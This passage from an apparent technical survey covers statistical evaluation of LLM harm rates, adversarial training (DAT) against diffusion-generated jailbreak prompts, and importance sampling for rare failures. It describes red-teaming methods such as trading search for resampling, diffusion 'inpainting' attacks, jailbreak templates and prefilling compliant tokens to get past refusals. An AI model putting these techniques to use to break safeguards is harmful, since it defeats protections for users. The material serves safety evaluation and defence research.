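$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat F) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[H(x)]}{m} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[H(x)(1-H(x))\big]}{mr}.$$

Extra responses per prompt shrink only the second term. In the million-prompt example, where ten prompts had a harm probability of 0.5 and the rest 0.000001, the two numerators are about 0.0000025 and 0.0000035. For the same total number of responses, taking 100 from each prompt instead of one makes the typical error about 6.5 times larger, because a test with a hundredth as many prompts is far more likely to miss the ten bad ones. If prompts take no effort to obtain and the aim is to estimate $F$,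 one response per prompt is best.

But one response can't show whether a prompt fails half the time or once in a million tries, and good test prompts are often scarce. Angell and colleagues had only their 313 harmful requests, so they sampled heavily at the second level. These are the results for all five models, as the share of requests with at least one harmful response:

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 responses at temperature 1 |
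|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo's 0.3% corresponds to a single request. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample sizes, and the order reversed only after about 1,000 responses per request.

The right-hand column counts a request if at least one of its 10,000 responses was judged harmful, so it shows how many requests produced harmful responses, but not how often. It also depends heavily on the judge, since a single false alarm is enough to count a request. Olmo gave no harmful response on 82% of requests, and for each of these the zero-failure bound on the probability of harm is 0.0003 at 95% confidence. Some of these bounds may be too low by chance. To have 95% confidence in the bounds on all 313 requests at once, each zero-failure bound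 would have to rise to about 0.0009.

Plain random sampling took more than 3 million responses per model, and the results don't guarantee anything about requests outside the 313 tested. Angell and colleagues use them mainly as a benchmark for a method based on importance sampling, which needs fewer responses.

### Dividing a budget between search and resampling

An attacker also chooses between trying more prompts and sampling more responses to one prompt, but finds prompts by searching rather than drawing them from a fixed distribution. If each response to a prompt has a 0.01 probability of being harmful, 200 responses will include at least one harmful response 87% of the time. The attacker can sample those responses or use the same computation to search for a better prompt.

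In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured this tradeoff for five automated attacks on four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. They saved every intermediate prompt from each search, sampled many responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, and then calculated what different allocations of computation would have achieved. Depending on the attack, one search step took as much computation as 35 to 392 extra responses of 256 tokens. Yet these attacks normally end with a single greedy response, which for one of them accounts for less than 0.01% of the computation.

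The most compute-efficient way to match the harm that the standard attacks achieved was to search less and take 100 to 200 responses at the end, which cut computation by up to a factor of 100. With the same computation as the standard attacks, taking more responses raised the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which an attack gets a harmful response, by up to 37 percentage points. Taking all the responses from the final prompt worked about as well as spreading them over the search.

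Sampling more responses changed the ranking of models here too. Under one attack with 250 search steps, the ASR with one response was 20% for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses, it was 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. For a version of Llama 3 8B with a specialised defence, it rose only from 2% to 11%.

Beyer and colleagues also compared the prompts at each step of a search with those at the first step. Of the five attacks, only one consistently found better prompts as it went on, though a second did so to a lesser extent. Some of the success that earlier work credited to clever searching may therefore have come from the extra tries. The most effective search made refusals rarer but didn't make the responses that weren't refusals more harmful.

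Searching can still save computation. With no attack, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 46% of the requests within 50 tries and to 65% within 1,000. Five steps of a search method that the paper introduces, followed by 50 responses, reached 64%. Each step takes as much computation as 92 responses, so the total is equivalent to about 510 responses, roughly half the computation of sampling 1,000.

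An ASR of this kind is evidence only for a lower bound on the supremum. It doesn't estimate $F$, because the prompts weren't drawn from a distribution of ordinary use.

### Certifying a prompt distribution

A bound on the failure rate means little unless readers know which prompt distribution it refers to. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language in which the evaluator writes the distribution as a short program. The program runs $n$ times, and the system turns the results into a Clopper–Pearson interval or a similar certificate.

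One of their examples generates conversations from a graph that the programmer supplies. Each node is a harmful question, and each edge joins two questions with similar meanings. Each run picks a question at random, moves to a random neighbour, and then moves to another that it hasn't used yet. The model answers the three questions in turn, with the earlier exchanges in its context, and the run counts as safe only if the judge passes all three responses. The certificate covers random three-question conversations from that graph.

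The runs must be independent and follow the same distribution. The judge therefore needs a fresh session for each run, and no tool may reuse stored responses or change version partway through.

Chaudhary and colleagues also tested two models that interpret images, using simulated driving scenes and 200 runs per condition. They asked whether a right turn was possible when the road was clear, so the correct answer was always yes. The 95% interval for the share of correct answers from Qwen2-VL-7B was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. They call this a critical safety risk, although the model's error in this test was being too cautious. The result was more alarming when Llava-1.5-7B had to decide whether the vehicle needed to stop, because its interval was only 19% to 30% in clear weather.

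Two hundred runs are plenty to detect differences of this size but far too few to rule out rare failures. Even with no failures in 200 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1.8%.

### Bounds from the model's own probabilities

Counting responses ignores something that an evaluator with full access to a model can look up, namely the exact probability of every token. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. If three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 lead to text that is already harmful, then the prompt's harm probability is at least 0.01. The evaluator can add up the probabilities of all the separate harmful branches found so far. The total can never exceed $H(x)$, however little of the tree the search has covered:

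$$\sum_{\text{harmful branches found}} \Pr(\text{branch} \mid x) \;\le\; H(x).$$

This bound is sound, meaning that it holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. It requires a definition of harm under which a response that becomes harmful stays harmful however it continues. In most of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues meet this condition by counting a response as harmful once it contains a word from a fixed list. Under this definition, a refusal that mentions one of the words also counts as harmful.

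To find harmful branches quickly, the method takes the difference between the model's average internal activity on 64 harmful responses and on 64 harmless ones. The search then expands the partial responses that are both probable and close to the harmful side. If this difference is a poor guide to harm, the bound is lower but still valid.

Guided search and plain sampling each had a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens. For one prompt to Phi-4, this allowed about 12 sampled responses. None was harmful, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the harm probability ran from 0 to 0.264. At a temperature of 1, guided search proved that this probability was at least 2 × 10^-14. For a prompt to Llama-3.2-3B, sampling again found no harmful responses, while guided search gave a lower bound of about 4 × 10^-7.

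These bounds prove that harm is possible even when responses are limited to the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step, as they were in these experiments, but they don't show that harm is likely enough to matter. When harm was common, the guided search did much worse than counting harmful responses in a random sample. For one prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, 10% of the sampled responses were harmful, which gave a Clopper–Pearson lower limit of 0.027, while the guided search proved a lower bound of only 6 × 10^-16. A developer with a small budget would learn more from running both methods than from either alone.

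Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, use a smaller tree and give up some rigour. They follow at most the two most likely tokens at each of eight steps, so the tree has at most 256 branches. A language model judges the text at the end of each branch, and the prompt's harmful reachability is the total probability of the branches judged harmful. They treat the probability of the discarded branches as unknown, and it can be large. If the two most likely tokens cover 80% of the probability at every step, the tree retains only 0.8^8, or about 17%, of the total probability.

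All four models refused all 100 test requests under greedy decoding. Their reachability was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for both Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, so testing one greedy response per request did not reveal a hundredfold difference. Kapoor and colleagues also applied 18 known jailbreak templates to each request and took the highest reachability among them. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.144 and the other three scored between 0.78 and 0.91.

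Eight tokens are barely enough for an opening phrase, so the judge mostly assesses whether the response starts to comply. A response that starts to comply may still end in a refusal, so reachability isn't a sound lower bound on the probability that a full response is harmful, but it does help predict that probability. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full responses to each of 540 prompts per model and compared the share that were harmful with the prompt's reachability. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.53 and 0.73. For each request, choosing the template with the highest reachability produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful responses as choosing one at random. Reachability is therefore a good way to decide which prompts to sample full responses from.

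Sound bounds for single prompts can also be combined into a certificate for a whole distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues did this with Beaver, a verifier that computes a lower and an upper bound for each prompt. The harm they tested for was revealing a private email address. For each of ten base requests, they drew 50 prompts at random, each with a different mixture of jailbreak instructions, averaged the lower and upper bounds separately, and widened the resulting range to allow for sampling error. The certified range for the probability of a leak averaged 24% to 48% for Qwen-3 4B and 10% to 61% for Llama-3.2 3B.

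When they took one response per prompt instead, the Clopper–Pearson interval for a leak was only 1% to 6% for both models. They attribute the gap to decoding, since the sampled responses came from the models' default settings, while Beaver's bounds cover every response the models could generate. A company that runs the model itself and keeps the default settings can use the lower figure. If it releases the model for others to run, anyone can change those settings, so Beaver's higher bounds become relevant.

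## Training a model on sampled harmful prompts

Evaluators use sampled prompts to measure a finished model, but developers can also train on them. In Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), a method from Hu and colleagues, a generative model writes many different prompts for each harmful response, and the target model learns to refuse them all. Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem and experiments. The theorem covers only a small part of what the training does, so the evidence for DAT comes mainly from the experiments.

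### Poor coverage and poor search

Adversarial training is meant to achieve a low population robust risk, but it can fail for two reasons. The training prompts may cover natural language poorly, which Hu and colleagues call approximation error, or the search around each prompt may not find the perturbation that raises the loss most, which they call optimisation error. They argue that earlier methods for language models improved the search but neglected coverage. Their evidence is that some trained models resist elaborate optimised strings but comply when a user puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a language with little text online.

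Attack prompts can be data-specific or model-specific. A data-specific prompt goes naturally with harmful text in general, so it tends to work on many models, since most of them were trained on similar text. A model-specific prompt exploits a quirk of one model and rarely works on another. Hu and colleagues took attack prompts made for Llama-3-8B and tried them on five other models. Prompts from a diffusion language model succeeded on those models far more often than prompts from two standard attacks.

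### Filling in the prompt before a response

Writing a prompt to fit a given response requires predicting tokens from later text, which an ordinary language model isn't trained to do. A diffusion language model learns the more flexible task of restoring a random share of tokens, hidden anywhere in a text, from the visible tokens on either side.

Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, use this ability to write attack prompts. They put 64 blank positions in front of a harmful response and let the model fill them in over 64 steps, while the response stays in place. In whatever order $\sigma$ the model fills the positions, the probabilities multiply:

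$$q(x \mid y) = \prod_{k=1}^{64} q\big(x_{\sigma(k)} \mid x_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, x_{\sigma(k-1)},\, y\big).$$

If a model represented every factor exactly, sampling each token from its factor would therefore sample the whole prompt from $q(x \mid y)$, with no need to compute the normalising constant in Bayes' rule.

Lüdke and colleagues' sampler uses greedy decoding instead of random draws, and it gets variety by hiding a random part of the response each time. The resulting prompts are plausible for the response, but they aren't draws from $q(x \mid y)$.

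An attacker can succeed even if most generated prompts fail. If one prompt in 200 works on the target model, a set of 1,000 independent prompts has a 99.3% chance of including at least one that works. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of Llama-3-8B on a mixture of real attack prompts and embedding perturbations, and Lüdke and colleagues tested the attack on this model. With 2,000 prompts per request, generated without any access to the target, the attack succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests. The same number of paraphrases from an uncensored Llama model succeeded on 20%.

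Success rates varied widely with the choice of generator. Against the same defended model, generators pretrained on 580 billion, 2.3 trillion and 20 trillion tokens succeeded on 5%, 80% and 88% of requests, respectively. The weakest also started out as an ordinary left-to-right model, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference. Diffusion models further trained to answer questions were poor attackers, apparently because they had lost the ability to produce a prompt from a response.

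### The training procedure

DAT turns this attack into training data:

1. Take an affirmative response to each of 100 harmful requests, or "behaviours", from the training part of HarmBench, a public benchmark.
2. For each response, generate 1,000 prompts with LLaDA-8B-Base, the diffusion model pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens.
3. Send every prompt to the target model, let a judge score what comes back, and keep the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour. This leaves 1,600 prompts out of 100,000.
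4. Perturb the embeddings of each remaining prompt by gradient ascent, for 20 steps when training Llama-3-8B and 40 steps for Qwen2.5-14B.
5. Update the model to refuse under the perturbation, and at the same time hold it near its old behaviour on ordinary conversations.

The last two steps repeat through six passes over the data. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}},\; x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta, y, y_{\text{ref}})\Big] + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}},$$

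where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{harm}}$ is the set of harmful responses, $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model's distribution, $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a refusal and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the benign data. The adversarial loss compares two log-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x+\delta).$$

Suppose the harmful response has a probability of 0.2 and the refusal 0.1. The loss is then log 2, or about 0.7. An update that moves the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.5 lowers it to about −3.9. (Hu and colleagues weight the two terms equally for Llama and put more weight on the refusal for Qwen.)

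A model could lower this loss by refusing everything, and the second part of the objective is there to prevent that. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model, with parameters $\theta_0$, and the current one, averaged over prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{ret}}}\left[\sum_{z} p_{\theta_0}(z \mid x) \log \frac{p_{\theta_0}(z \mid x)}{p_\theta(z \mid x)}\right].$$

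It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows when the new model gives a low probability to text the old model would often write.

### The fidelity theorem

Write $\ell(x,y)$ for the robust loss, and $\tilde q(y)$ for the distribution of harmful responses in natural language. The developer would like to lower the risk over true prompts but can only sample prompts from the generator:

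$$R_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \tilde q}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q(x \mid y)}[\ell(x,y)], \qquad R_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \tilde q}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)}[\ell(x,y)].$$

How far apart these can be depends on the total variation distance between the two prompt distributions. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

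which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no prompt is possible under both. The theorem of Hu and colleagues has two assumptions: the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the distance between $q(x \mid y)$ and $p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)$, averaged over harmful responses, is at most $\varepsilon$. Then

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

The proof is short. For a fixed response $y$,

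$$\Big|\sum_x \big(q(x \mid y) - p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)\big)\,\ell(x,y)\Big| \;\le\; M\sum_x \big|q(x \mid y) - p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)\big| \;=\; 2M\,\mathrm{TV}\big(q(\cdot \mid y),\, p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot \mid y)\big).$$

Averaging over $y$ gives the result, because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. For example, with $M$ = 1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, if the risk on generated prompts is 0.02, the risk on true prompts is at most 0.12.

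Two numbers between $-M$ and $M$ can't differ by more than $2M$, so the theorem's bound is trivial at $\varepsilon$ = 1 and nearly trivial just below it. Hu and colleagues don't measure $\varepsilon$, which can't be measured directly because the true distribution $q$ is unknown. One reason to expect a large value is that small errors in each token add up over a whole prompt. Suppose every token is a choice between two options that are equally likely in reality, and the generator gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is only 0.1 for one token but about 0.58 for a prompt of 64 such tokens. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) adds a concern about the attack on which DAT is built: developers usually filter harmful material out of pretraining data, so a diffusion model may be poor at modeling which prompts precede a harmful response.

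Hu and colleagues show that the generated prompts are diverse and transfer well between models, but neither property limits $\varepsilon$, since prompts can differ widely from one another and still be unlike what people write. A high attack success rate doesn't limit it either, because a generator that always wrote the same effective prompt would have a perfect success rate and an $\varepsilon$ close to 1.

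The other constant, $M$, is just as uncertain. The loss is a difference of logarithms, so it has no limit in either direction as one of the probabilities approaches zero. Hu and colleagues note that clipping the loss would enforce a limit, but in training they removed the loss thresholds used in earlier work because the model became more robust without them. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) later examined the released models and found that in DAT's version of Qwen2.5-14B, the log-probability of harmful answers had fallen by an average of 105.8 per token, a factor of about 10^46. They measured this without perturbations, so it isn't the robust loss itself. But if $M$ were 100, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.005 to bring the guaranteed gap under 1.

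### Between the theorem and the training run

The quantity that training lowers differs from $R_{\text{diff}}$ in several ways. Let $R_{\text{keep}}$ be the robust risk over generated prompts that pass the filter, $R_{1600}$ the average robust loss on the 1,600 training prompts, and $R_{\text{steps}}$ the same average with the loss that gradient ascent actually reaches. Then

$$R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{steps}} = (R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}) + (R_{\text{diff}} - R_{\text{keep}}) + (R_{\text{keep}} - R_{1600}) + (R_{1600} - R_{\text{steps}}).$$

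The theorem bounds only the first bracket.

Filtering accounts for $R_{\text{diff}} - R_{\text{keep}}$. If a filter keeps a share $a$ of a distribution, the discarded prompts' total probability falls from $1-a$ to zero, so the distance between the original and filtered distributions is exactly $1-a$. Keeping 16 of 1,000 prompts gives a distance of about 0.984. Even with a perfect generator, applying the theorem to the filtered prompts would only guarantee a gap of at most $1.97M$, and the gap cannot exceed $2M$ even without the theorem.

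Selecting prompts this way is useful because a safety team cares more about prompts that work than about typical ones, and an average over the most effective 1.6% is closer to a worst case than an average over all of them. If the 16 selected prompts still had the highest losses after training, $R_{\text{keep}}$ would be at least as large as $R_{\text{diff}}$, and lowering it would be a cautious way to lower both. But the filter ranks prompts by their effect on the model before training, so some of the 984 discarded prompts for each behaviour may work better than the selected ones on the trained model.

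The finite sample accounts for $R_{\text{keep}} - R_{1600}$. The model trains on the same 1,600 prompts six times and adjusts to them, so its average loss on them will probably be lower than on new prompts of the same kind. These prompts are also based on only 100 harmful responses, which come from a benchmark's list instead of the distribution $\tilde q$.

The last bracket, $R_{1600} - R_{\text{steps}}$, can't be negative, because gradient ascent never exceeds the true maximum. DAT doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so $x + \delta$ can be any list of embeddings of the same length as $x$. The exact maximum therefore depends on the response and the length of the prompt but not on its wording, and better training prompts would make no difference if DAT trained on that maximum. They make a difference in practice because the ascent stops after 20 or 40 steps, while it is still close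 to the original prompt.

It is more consistent to read $\ell$ as the loss after that fixed number of steps. The proof still works, since it needs only a bounded function of the prompt and response. But the theorem then compares average losses after short searches, not average losses in the local worst case.

### Results against five attacks

Hu and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, using five attacks. GCG uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to add to the request. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request over 20 rounds. Best-of-N makes 1,000 random changes to spelling, capital letters and word order. The direct attack samples 1,000 responses to the unchanged request at temperature 1. Inpainting sends 1,024 prompts generated by a diffusion model. An attack counts as successful if the judge scores any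 response above 0.5 out of 1.

These are the success rates on Llama-3-8B, in percent, where the last column counts a request if at least one of the five attacks succeeded:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| Perturbations only | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
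| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

DAT's 36% compares with 77% for the next best method, MixAT. With 100 requests, the Clopper–Pearson intervals are roughly 27% to 46% and 68% to 85%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in which requests were chosen. On Qwen2.5-14B the gap was wider, at 18% against 75%. Two other defences, which alter the model's internal activations, were both at 94% on Llama.

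The second and third rows support the idea that there are two separate errors. Training with embedding perturbations on ordinary harmful requests stopped Best-of-N completely but barely affected inpainting. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbations worked against inpainting but not against Best-of-N. Only the combination worked against both, although it did slightly worse against inpainting than training on diffusion prompts alone.

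However, DAT's advantage over MixAT comes almost entirely from one attack, which uses the same kind of generator as DAT's training prompts. The rate at which at least one of the other four attacks succeeds must lie between the highest of their individual rates and the sum of those rates. On Llama, that is between 8% and 18% for DAT and between 4% and 10% for MixAT. On Qwen, it is between 5% and 8% for DAT and between 5% and 7% for MixAT. DAT has therefore shown no advantage over MixAT against attacks that don't resemble DAT's training data.

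Defending against this attack is still valuable, because it breaks every other defence and anyone with a public diffusion model can run it. The test requests were also different from the training requests, so the model hadn't just memorised them. But the result doesn't establish that DAT works for natural language in general. Hu and colleagues didn't test past-tense or translated requests, even though they use those failures to introduce the problem. A better generator may also find prompts that DAT's generator missed. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, trained a diffusion model further to write effective attacks, and it beat the original model against several older defences.

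### The evidence for more prompts and for filtering

In a separate experiment on Llama-3-8B, Hu and colleagues varied the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour. The success rate of inpainting fell from 54% with one prompt to 22% with 16. (The main results give 32% for what appears to be the same configuration, so differences of ten points may not mean much.) They regard the decline as evidence for their theorem. But $\varepsilon$ is a property of the generator, so drawing more prompts doesn't change it. More prompts reduce the finite-sample error, which the theorem omits.

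They also compared training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour with training on the 16 least effective of the same 1,000. After adjustment for how often the models complied with harmless requests, inpainting failed to break 78% of test requests when the model was trained on the most effective prompts and 39% when it was trained on the least effective. Training on a single highly effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%, which was also better than training on the 16 least effective. This is good evidence that the amount of data doesn't explain the benefit and that effective prompts are more useful for training than ineffective ones.

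It does not compare the best 16 prompts with 16 chosen at random from the 1,000, which is the comparison that matters most for the theory. Random prompts would follow the generator's distribution, as the theorem requires. If they worked as well as the best 16, filtering would be unnecessary, but if they worked much worse, DAT's success would come more from selecting strong attacks than from matching the distribution of natural language.

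*CHASE* (2026) suggests that the source of the training prompts matters. It trains one model to rewrite harmful requests and another to resist them. It then repeated the defence training with prompts from PAIR instead of the rewrites, keeping everything else the same. Attack success fell by 28.6% on average, compared with 43.2% for the original version, and the PAIR-trained model was weakest against the attacks that least resembled PAIR.

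It is also possible to emphasise hard prompts without discarding the others. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average loss over training examples with

$$c \,\log\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\mathcal{L}/c}\big],$$

apart from a term that doesn't depend on the model. This gives each example a weight proportional to $e^{\mathcal{L}/c}$. With $c$ = 1, an example with a loss of 3 has about 7.4 times the weight of one with a loss of 1. With $c$ = 10, it has only 1.2 times the weight. The weights follow the current model, so a prompt that becomes dangerous halfway through training gains influence, which can't happen after a filter has removed it. The method also sets an explicit limit on how far the weighted examples may depart from the original data. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the average success of four attacks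 from 44% to 21% when added to one existing form of adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues haven't tried it on diffusion prompts, but it would suit DAT's 1,000 prompts per behaviour if the computation were affordable.

### The cost in helpfulness

XSTest is a set of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Before training, Llama-3-8B complied with 165 of them and Qwen2.5-14B with 187. After DAT, both complied with 116. Llama's scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests hardly changed, while Qwen's fell by 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points.

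Other training methods also lower compliance on XSTest. Llama trained with perturbations alone also answered 116 prompts, and Llama trained with MixAT answered 114. A developer can recover some helpfulness by giving the benign data more weight or taking fewer perturbation steps. At a compliance rate close to the original model's, though, DAT was only about as robust to inpainting as earlier adversarial training methods, and inpainting broke models trained with those methods on most requests.

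### A re-test with a stronger attack

Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran the same five kinds of attack on the DAT models that Hu and colleagues had released. At least one attack succeeded on 47% of requests to DAT's Llama, up from 36% in Hu and colleagues' results, and on 44% of requests to DAT's Qwen, up from 18%. Nearly all of the increase came from Akhondzadeh and colleagues' implementation of PAIR, which succeeded on 38% of requests to Llama, up from 8%, and on 35% of requests to Qwen, up from zero. Inpainting's success rate on Llama fell from 32% to 15%.

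The model weights were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the attacks. The re-test's version of PAIR was also much more effective on the undefended models. DAT still did far better than the two activation-based defences, which had attack success rates of 96% and 98% on Llama in the re-test. MixAT did slightly better than DAT against PAIR on Llama in the original test but wasn't re-tested, so it is unknown how the two compare under the newer attacks.

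The re-test also showed that DAT's Qwen avoids harm mostly by repeating one stock refusal. Its 100,000 responses to plainly worded harmful requests contained only 268 different texts, and one of them made up 99.66% of the total. The original model had given 99,699 different responses. DAT had made its stock refusal more likely and other refusals much less likely than before. This fits the loss function, which raises the probability of one refusal, lowers the probability of one harmful response, and doesn't directly affect anything else the model might write.

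Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove a version of this point. If a model's next-token probabilities could vary independently at every point in a response, two models could have the same training loss even though one always returned to a refusal after starting to comply and the other never did. Real networks share parameters between these points, so the proof doesn't establish how a trained model will behave. The researchers therefore tested one. People who run an open model themselves can write the beginning of its response, so the researchers started the responses of DAT's Qwen with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. The model no longer refused outright. It complied in a minority of cases, and in the rest it mostly stopped early or repeated the same token.

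The paper's own method, Adversarial Self-Distillation, trains the model on its own responses to attacks. A frozen copy of the model receives the request without the attack, and the attacked model learns to match the copy's probabilities at every token, including after it has begun to comply. The rate for any attack fell to 8% on Llama and 14% on Qwen, and two rounds applied on top of DAT's Qwen brought it to 1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with DAT's, because Adversarial Self-Distillation trained on every family of attack in the test except the direct attack on Qwen, while DAT trained only on diffusion prompts.

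Qwen also complied with fewer of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, at 78 compared with 125 for DAT and 210 for the original model in the same re-test. A low attack success rate is easy to reach if the model doesn't also have to be helpful. When one round of training on Llama left out the benign data, only 1% of the harmful requests succeeded, but the model complied with none of the 250 harmless prompts.

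## Importance sampling for rare harmful outputs

Training a model to refuse more reliably makes its remaining failures harder to measure. Plain random sampling needs about 100 million draws to measure a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10%, but importance sampling can need far fewer. The evaluator draws from a proposal distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for its increased frequency. The main danger is that the proposal misses one kind of failure, which makes the estimate too low even though its calculated error can still be small.

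### Reweighting the draws

Let $z$ be whatever the evaluator samples, which may be a prompt, a response or a pair of both. Write $p(z)$ for its probability under the real distribution, $q(z)$ for its probability under the proposal, and $h(z)$ for the judge's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ gives

$$F = \sum_z p(z)\,h(z) = \sum_z q(z)\,\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,h(z) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[w(z)\,h(z)\big], \qquad w(z) = \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}.$$

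The ratio $w(z)$ is the importance weight. The evaluator draws $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from the proposal and averages the weighted verdicts:

$$\hat F_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w(z_i)\,h(z_i).$$

If the proposal makes a failure 1,000 times more common, that failure counts for a thousandth as much.

In the million-prompt example, ten prompts had a harm probability of 0.5, the others had 0.000001, and the failure rate was 0.000006. Suppose an evaluator suspects the ten bad prompts and uses a proposal that picks from them half the time and from the ordinary prompts the other half. Each bad prompt is now drawn with probability 0.05 instead of 0.000001, so its weight is 0.00002. With 1,000 draws and one response to each, about 250 responses will be harmful, and the estimate will be about 250 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 0.000005. A plain sample of the same size would almost never contain a harmful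 response.

This estimate is a sixth too low because 500 draws of ordinary prompts almost never include a failure. In about one test in 2,000, an ordinary prompt does fail, and its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 0.002, which is far too high. The estimate is unbiased only because these rare jumps offset the usual shortfall.

The identity requires the proposal to cover every failure, meaning that $q(z)$ must be above zero wherever $p(z)h(z)$ is. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) state the requirement in this form in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. If the evaluator never drew ordinary prompts, the estimate would settle at 0.000005 however large the sample. The proposal can leave out harmless outcomes because they add zero to the sum.

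### The best proposal and the effective sample size

The ideal proposal is the real distribution restricted to failures:

$$q^*(z) = \frac{p(z)\,h(z)}{F}.$$

Every draw from the ideal proposal is a failure with a weight of exactly $F$, so a single draw would give the right answer. But calculating its probabilities requires knowing $F$, which is what the evaluator wants to find. The formula is still a useful guide. The ideal proposal makes every failure more common by the same factor, $1/F$, so a practical one should reach all kinds of failure and raise their probabilities by similar factors. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "under-coverage" for a proposal that gives too little probability to failures that matter under the real distribution.

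Beh and colleagues show how much a good proposal can reduce the number of draws needed in a simple case. Outcomes follow a normal distribution in many dimensions, and an outcome is a failure if it lies beyond a threshold in one direction. Plain sampling needs many more than $1/F$ draws. With the best normal distribution as the proposal, the number of draws needed stops growing as failures become rarer. But the evaluator has to know the direction almost exactly to keep this advantage. A language model's failures are unlikely to lie in a single direction, and the evaluator has to find the right directions from limited data.

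The variance of the estimate shows what uneven weights cost:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat F_{\text{IS}}) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[w(z)^2 h(z)\big] - F^2\Big).$$

Squaring the weights makes a few large ones dominate. Evaluators often summarise the unevenness with the effective sample size (ESS), which for the failures in a sample is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i h_i\big)^2}{\sum_i (w_i h_i)^2}.$$

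Four failures with equal weights have an effective sample size (ESS) of 4. If one has a weight of 97 and the others have weights of 1, the ESS is about 1.06, and the estimate depends almost entirely on one draw. A low ESS is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but the formula includes only the failures that were sampled, so a high ESS is a much weaker reason to trust one.

### A precise estimate that is five times too low

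Suppose a model responds harmfully to a certain request in one of two ways. It gives a direct answer with a probability of 0.00002, or it puts the same information into a story with a probability of 0.00008. The harm probability is therefore 0.0001. The evaluator's proposal gives direct answers half the time but produces such stories only once in a million responses. For simplicity, suppose all direct answers have the same weight, and so do all stories:

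$$w_{\text{direct}} = \frac{0.00002}{0.5} = 0.00004, \qquad w_{\text{story}} = \frac{0.00008}{0.000001} = 80.$$

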